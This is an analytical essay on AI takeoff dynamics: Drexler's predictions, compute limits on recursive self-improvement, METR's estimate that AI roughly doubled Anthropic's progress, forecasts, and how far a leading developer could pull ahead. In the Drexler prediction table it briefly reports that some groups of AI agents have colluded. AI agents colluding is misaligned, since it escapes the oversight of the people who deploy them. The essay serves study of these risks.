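The need for a patchwork has become less obvious since the paper came out in December 2025. The paper argued that individual agents were far from general, partly because most models could not reliably complete software tasks that took people three hours. By late 2026, a single model could contribute to a much wider range of long projects. Networks of agents may still extend what AI can do, but the agents in them may already be quite general.

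Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen go further and claim that many narrow AIs could behave like one superintelligence. In a company, accountants, engineers and lawyers each do a limited job, but the company as a whole can pursue a goal for decades. Similarly, if AI systems shared information and one of them assigned the work, outsiders might find them as hard to resist as a single agent. Narrow components are therefore not enough to make a system safe. But the comparison leaves open whether narrow AIs would develop a common goal by themselves, since companies rely on owners and managers to set one.

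How much a group of agents adds to its members' abilities is also uncertain. Naam (2026) finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel mostly makes work faster. The gains on harder problems shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs, though he says the experimental evidence is limited. A possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. But a smaller group might have found the same solution more slowly, so it's unclear how much the swarm contributed beyond speed.

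### Drexler's predictions one by one

Drexler's predictions about how companies would develop and release AI have done better than his predictions about specialised training.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models stay fixed between releases | Held | Leading companies still train a model and then release numbered versions |
| Development stays separate from use | Mostly held | Customers get tested versions, but developers use new models for their own work before release |
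| AI can help improve AI without rewriting itself | Held | Developers use language models to produce training data and feedback for other models |
| Teams with limited tasks do large jobs | Held for some jobs | The Fermat proof worked this way, but it was easy to divide and check |
| Efficient training removes skills unrelated to a system's task | Failed for leading models | One model can do mathematics, programming and engineering |
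| Broad training brings no compelling advantage | Failed | Developers adapt foundation models because this costs far less than starting again for each task |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Undecided | People want to delegate long projects, but most of these still have a definite end |
| Developers can readily prevent collusion | Undecided | Some groups of agents have colluded, and many teams lack the diversity Drexler recommended |
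| No single system will contain a world-class AI research process | Undecided | General models do more and more research work, but people still direct much of it |
| Leaders will keep major strategic decisions | Undecided | People set the goals of the Fermat project, which was not a strategic decision of this kind |
| Superintelligent services will come before superintelligent agents | Undecided | Neither exists across the full range of human abilities |

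Both failures come from underestimating how much a model gains by learning many things together. Neither counts against Drexler's account of recursive improvement.

It may never be clear whether the prediction about a single research system was right. If 1,000 copies of one model ran a company's research, a critic could call them a single general-purpose system, while Drexler could call them a team of services.

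The order in which superintelligent services and agents arrive could be just as hard to judge. A company might assemble a team of superhuman services and then give it an open-ended goal, such as making the company as powerful as possible. Services would have come before agents, as Drexler predicted, but the gap might perhaps be only as long as it took someone to write the instructions. His plan to use services to prepare defences against dangerous agents would need a much longer gap.

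## Would limited computing power stop the software feedback loop?

Automated researchers, whether specialised services or copies of one general model, have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training AI. More efficient software lets a company run more researchers on the same chips. If it doesn't also let them run more useful experiments, research will soon be short of computing power instead of labour, and the software feedback loop could stall.

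### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe this problem with a constant-elasticity formula like the one Hanson used to combine growth modes. If *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments, research output is

[*aL*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*K*^*p*]^(1/*p*)

Here *a* is the weight on labour, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1/(1 − *p*). (Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 was for the elasticity between research tasks.)

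Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and AI labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(*L* × *K*), so output rises to 10. At an elasticity of 2, *p* is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
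|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

A ceiling of 2 would end the loop because improvements keep getting harder to find. Suppose research has reached that ceiling, *r* is 1.2 and the next doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Each doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, but research can't go any faster, so ten doublings would take about a century. In the basic model, which ignores experiments, they would take 19 months.

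At an elasticity of 2, research output eventually grows almost in proportion to labour, so the loop works much as in the basic model and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, with equal weights on labour and computing power, doubling labour raises output by only 41%, so *r* would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive general versions of these conditions. They find that at an elasticity below 1, an explosion is possible only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

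### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital come from industries other than AI. Researchers at Epoch AI have cited a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit software progress to five or six times its present speed if labour and capital were weighted equally. But a factory's need for machines may be a poor guide to an AI researcher's need for chips.

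Whitfill and Wu therefore looked at AI companies directly, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for its research. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company will use more compute per researcher, and the elasticity can be inferred from the size of the increase. Compute per researcher would rise by 41% at an elasticity of 0.5, double at 1 and quadruple at 2.

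This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute a weak constraint. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

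The same data can lead to opposite answers, as in this invented example. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher, and their largest training runs also grow 100-fold. In terms of raw compute, a tenfold fall in price has led to a 100-fold rise in use per researcher, so the elasticity is 2. But if compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments, each researcher has as many as before, even though each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies have not replaced any experiments with labour, so the elasticity is zero.

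The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

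The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. But this test is weak because they had calculated research compute from training compute.

More recent work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They conclude that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way.

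Even an elasticity of 1, which sets no ceiling, could be too low for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of a leading company's research spending. At an elasticity of 1, labour would then have a weight of one-third, so the effective value of *r* would be a third of the usual estimate. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow.

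### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Whether they can depends partly on where past gains came from. An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones.

An influential study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test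 brought the total to less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design at reaching an easy target. At a harder target, which required more compute, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, and that better balancing model size and training data improved it another 3.7-fold. Counted in doublings, these two changes made up 88% of the gain the researchers could explain.

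Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from using the same few ideas with more and more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons, a series of ever larger modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to a standard transformer.

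Eth and Davidson had already lowered their estimate of *r* to allow for a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues cite gains that depend on scale as another reason to expect a lower value. With a fixed stock of chips, the transformer would still have brought a large gain, but that gain would not have grown every year.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold. They also didn't test improvements in data or in training after the initial phase.

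Better data may explain much of the remaining progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but other improvements in data could let automated researchers make progress without larger training runs. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

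### Finding improvements with small experiments

An improvement that depends on scale may still be easy to discover. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, and its advantage visibly grew with size. Automated researchers with modest computers could have noticed both.

Other improvements are harder to spot. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem. It became important only as models grew.

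Josephson's team tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any model size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10-fold to 50-fold or more in the literature for the largest advances that depend on scale. This difference supports the view that the biggest gains require a lot of compute. But the team took the larger figures from other studies instead of testing the same improvements at several sizes.

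Small experiments can also mislead researchers. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Influential scaling laws from 2020, which predicted how to divide compute between model size and training data, allotted too little to data, partly because they came from small models. Researchers corrected them in 2022.

The main reply to the compute objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs and also increases the number of researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, argues that if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so research output doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them,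 and limited compute no longer caps it.

This works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same ability while the company's best models improve. Otherwise, each experiment has to grow along with the best models, and the efficiency gain disappears. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If research depended on them, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

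Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than they did a few years ago. Companies with a lot of compute may be able to skip full-sized tests because they can run medium-sized ones. Another explanation, suggested by Gundlach and colleagues' results, is that measured progress stayed fast because growing training runs kept increasing the value of old ideas, even if new ones were becoming harder to find.

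Automated researchers could also get more from the same compute by choosing better experiments, stopping failing runs early, making code more efficient and predicting more results from small models. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that holds even with compute fixed, a ceiling of 2 is far too low. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate the importance of choosing experiments well because it is part of their job.

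Companies' ability to reorganise is another reason to expect a higher elasticity. A factory that gets more workers may have nothing for them to do this year, but over time it can adopt methods that use more labour. AI researchers might find such methods within days or weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, gives some idea of what is possible with less computing power. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. However, Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most useful improvements work best at large scale.

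Davidson's best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, research could still become about 30 times as fast before reaching its ceiling, so limited compute would do little to prevent the early stages of an explosion. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Epoch AI's article leans towards a strong compute bottleneck but still gives about a 15% chance of a similar gain, which is within Davidson's range.

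### An experiment that could decide it

Present-day research speeds can't settle whether limited computing power would stop the loop. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up and has found no evident compute bottleneck so far, but a speed-up of that size would be possible at any elasticity in the table.

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and should start running experiments. They suggest randomly giving researchers different compute budgets, then comparing how many improvements each finds. They also want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomising both labour and compute. Because human researchers are expensive, companies could use AI labour instead. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with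 twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be even cheaper.

The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2. Managers are unlikely to guess accurately enough to distinguish these cases. The differences become obvious only when labour increases much more, so a trial with AI labour would be more useful.

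A leading AI company could test whether limited compute would stall the software loop by giving similar teams the same compute for experiments but randomly assigning them 1, 10 or 100 times as much AI labour. It would also vary compute among teams with equal labour, to estimate how much each input contributes to progress. After several months, it would test each team's best training method on models of several sizes, up to nearly the size of the company's largest. The loop would probably stall if 100 times the labour produced only about twice as much progress, while compute would be a minor obstacle if it produced 30 times as much.

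The company would then repeat the trial with a larger target model. Whitfill and Wu's measure based on frontier experiments would be more accurate if teams needed proportionally more compute to find equally valuable improvements, and raw compute would be more accurate otherwise.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies could afford the largest tests. The trial might also underestimate the elasticity if teams needed more than a few months to learn how to use so much labour. And today's AI may be worse than people at choosing experiments, so a disappointing result could come from poorly chosen experiments instead of a shortage of chips.

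## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until AI companies run such trials, the best evidence on the feedback loop is how much AI has sped up research so far. People often confuse two ways of measuring this. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The speed-up of AI progress is how many times faster the models improve. It is usually much smaller than labour uplift, because progress also depends on computing power.

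### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of one company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, and that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

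METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with clear answers, such as repairing a program so that it passes a test. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a LessWrong comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

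Analysing the scores in other ways gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent acceleration look larger than it is, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Whether the data show a faster rate of progress also depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate before and after. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay tried a compromise, with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before, and found that it matched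 the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models seem to be earlier or later versions of public ones, so the graph has fewer independent observations than points.

METR had the right to publish its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it were very uncertain. Outsiders can check the index but have to trust METR's judgement about the rest.

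There are some grounds for that trust. METR takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), points out that most public information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

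Anthropic's own account was close to METR's, at least in private. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure, above twofold, plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

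### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from people finding better training methods, with AI's contribution growing later.

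METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Some researchers saw "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a cause of faster progress, and one of them considered it the biggest cause. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

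Computing power for experiments is a further candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute in proportion. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

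labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress. If that share applies to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% and research compute for 36%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what the company did. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Regular figures on this division would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company has started to share.

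Only the part of the speedup due to labour counts towards the software feedback loop, because that loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips. It is fair to credit AI with the added compute as well when explaining why Anthropic sped up, since AI made more experiments worth running.

### Cotra's calculation

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

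Suppose training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original growth instead of half, their progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain. This step assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, which fits METR's finding.

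To estimate how much labour faster algorithmic gains need, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important, and that they combine as in the previous section's formula with an elasticity of 1. Output then rises with the square root of labour. If compute for experiments has not grown faster than before, as Cotra assumes, algorithmic gains 2 to 3 times as fast need 4 to 9 times the labour.

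The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Suppose, for example, that algorithms need to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of 6.25. If progress so far has made each further improvement take 25% more work, the required uplift rises to about 9.8. Cotra's own figure is "maybe" 10, though a substantially higher or lower one would not be surprising.

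An uplift of 10 means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to one another. Cotra compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine more people for each existing researcher would achieve much less, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

Most of the uncertainty is in how algorithmic gains relate to labour. The table shows how much uplift the same algorithmic gains would require under other assumptions, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

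| Assumption about research | Algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute matter equally (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third (from companies' spending) | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Research compute grows by the same factor as labour | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with labour, an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough. That would be a large increase in working speed, but far below 10.

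### Measuring labour uplift directly

Cotra notes that the figure of 10 is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at about 12. The agreement is less convincing because such reports have not been very reliable.

In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, AI tools made software developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A follow-up gave some signs of a speed-up, but in a February update METR (2026) called the results very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was, because of problems with who took part. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once. METR still thought it likely, based on conversations with participants, that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

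In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The median estimate for speed was higher, at 3 times as fast. Speed can increase more than value, for example when AI helps people with work they would otherwise have skipped. Participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

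Anthropic's own staff surveys have had similar problems. METR (2026) judged that one survey, used in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treated even a fourfold uplift as very unlikely. It proposed that such surveys ask a stricter question, namely whether the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour.

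Researchers' output is easier to count than the time AI saves them. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them gave a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the true uplift is lower. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

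These measurements are strong evidence that AI is helping, but they don't show whether the uplift at Anthropic is closer to 2 or 12. The METR survey is also a poor guide to Anthropic in late 2026, because researchers there had stronger unreleased models and could use far more AI than most people can afford.

### Google DeepMind and other researchers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

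By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). AI may have begun to help much more in the weeks after the October report, but it seems at least as likely that he was using the term more loosely. He gave no figures, so his remark is weaker evidence than that report.

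DeepMind's report is compatible with a substantial labour uplift. If AI doubles researchers' speed, algorithmic progress becomes 1.41 times as fast on Cotra's assumptions. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, overall progress then becomes only 1.21 times as fast, which would be easy to miss in a noisy index. A tenfold uplift would be much harder to miss, because overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

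Before most of this evidence existed, researchers already disagreed about how important automation was. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers an expert workshop held in July 2025. Some observers saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming and that rapid acceleration would follow, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The experts at the workshop also disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but the workshop's first conclusion was that automated research could be a source of major strategic surprise.

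METR's findings surprised many of the people who follow the subject most closely. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. By this estimate, the real acceleration was about five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, even though the group had found that AI's abilities in 2025 lagged behind that scenario.

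All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, if companies do not deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. In his version of the AI Futures Model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 was also less than 4%.

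The group used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
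| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent. Most use Anthropic's data, and several rely on METR's estimate or on researchers' reports of their own uplift, which the group accepts may be too high. The earliest date also comes from the small minority of simulations in which progress had already become this fast. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because it misrepresents how AI research works, those simulations could be misleading too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model gave later dates, because this implied slower growth since May than in most of its fast simulations.

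The revision shows how strongly forecasts depended on the assumption that AI was not yet helping much with AI research. Christiano's new forecast also relied partly on METR's findings.

### What a doubling shows about takeoff

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, because it is already better at this research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating after that. He divides the feedback loop into three parts and considers what METR found about each.

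Better AI has added more research labour than Davidson expected, so this part of the loop looks much stronger. The added labour has also sped up research without being severely limited by compute, which he takes as evidence against the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. But he had always thought it more plausible that compute would become a constraint later, and the new evidence does not rule that out. His estimate of how much progress a given research effort produces has risen only a little.

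His conclusion about compute depends on Anthropic having achieved the speed-up mostly with labour. If it also gave researchers much more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the same acceleration could have happened even under a strict compute bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but a company that keeps buying chips may avoid a bottleneck that would stop a company with a fixed stock.

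The nuclear reactor analogy gives a rough idea of how far a doubling is from a runaway loop. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, every month of progress from other sources leads to another 0.7 months through AI, which corresponds to a multiplication factor of about 0.41. With Tadepalli's lower share for AI, the speed-up is about 1.4 and the factor about 0.28. Both factors are above the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate but well below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining loop. The factor could still rise quickly if AI took over the steps that people now do, and one year's average is weak evidence about whether it will.

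Cotra argues that the speed-up will probably compound as AI improves, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A July note from METR (2026) lists ways such an acceleration could stall. Data, training compute or experiments might run short, or AI might become good at research without becoming equally good at other work. METR did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

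Benchmarks may become less useful for telling these futures apart. METR warned in its assessment that AI was reaching the top of many of Anthropic's tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models, reports that research abilities are getting harder to measure. The most informative evidence would be Anthropic's rate of progress a year from now, published with the growth in its research compute. If AI were doing most of the research by then and progress were still only about twice its old rate, the feedback loop would look weak. But even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

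## Would one developer pull far ahead of the others?

METR's finding concerns one company, Anthropic. If AI keeps speeding up the company's research and helps its rivals less, Anthropic could end up far ahead. So could any other developer that automated its research first. The size of the lead would depend on how soon the other developers sped up too.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its closest rival when it automates its research and starts moving ten times as fast. The rival, still moving at today's pace, needs four months to reach the point where the leader sped up. By then, the leader has made further progress that would take 40 months at today's pace. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the best models of mid-2026.

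At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

The table gives the gap between the two developers, in months of progress at today's pace.

| Time since the leader sped up | Rival never speeds up | Rival speeds up after four months | Rival speeds up after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
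| 1 month | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 months | 40 | 40 | 13 |
| 12 months | 112 | 40 | 13 |

If the rival reaches the same speed four months later, the gap stops growing at 40 months of progress. The rival is still four months behind on the calendar, because it now makes 40 months of progress in four months. If it instead speeds up after one month, perhaps by copying the leader's research tools, its lag on the calendar falls to about 40 days.

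These figures apply only if the faster pace stays constant. If the pace kept doubling every four months, the gap would grow from 40 months of progress to 80 and then 160, although the rival would still reach each level four months after the leader. If the leader instead reached the limit of what its chips could do, the rival would catch up four months later.

The size of the gap may matter less than what the leader can do in those four months. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that state first.

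### How rivals catch up

Copying something is much easier once you know it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite having little public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power. But even a rival that learned every detail on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

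Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. They move to the leading developer as well as away from it, though, and the richest companies can pay the most. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

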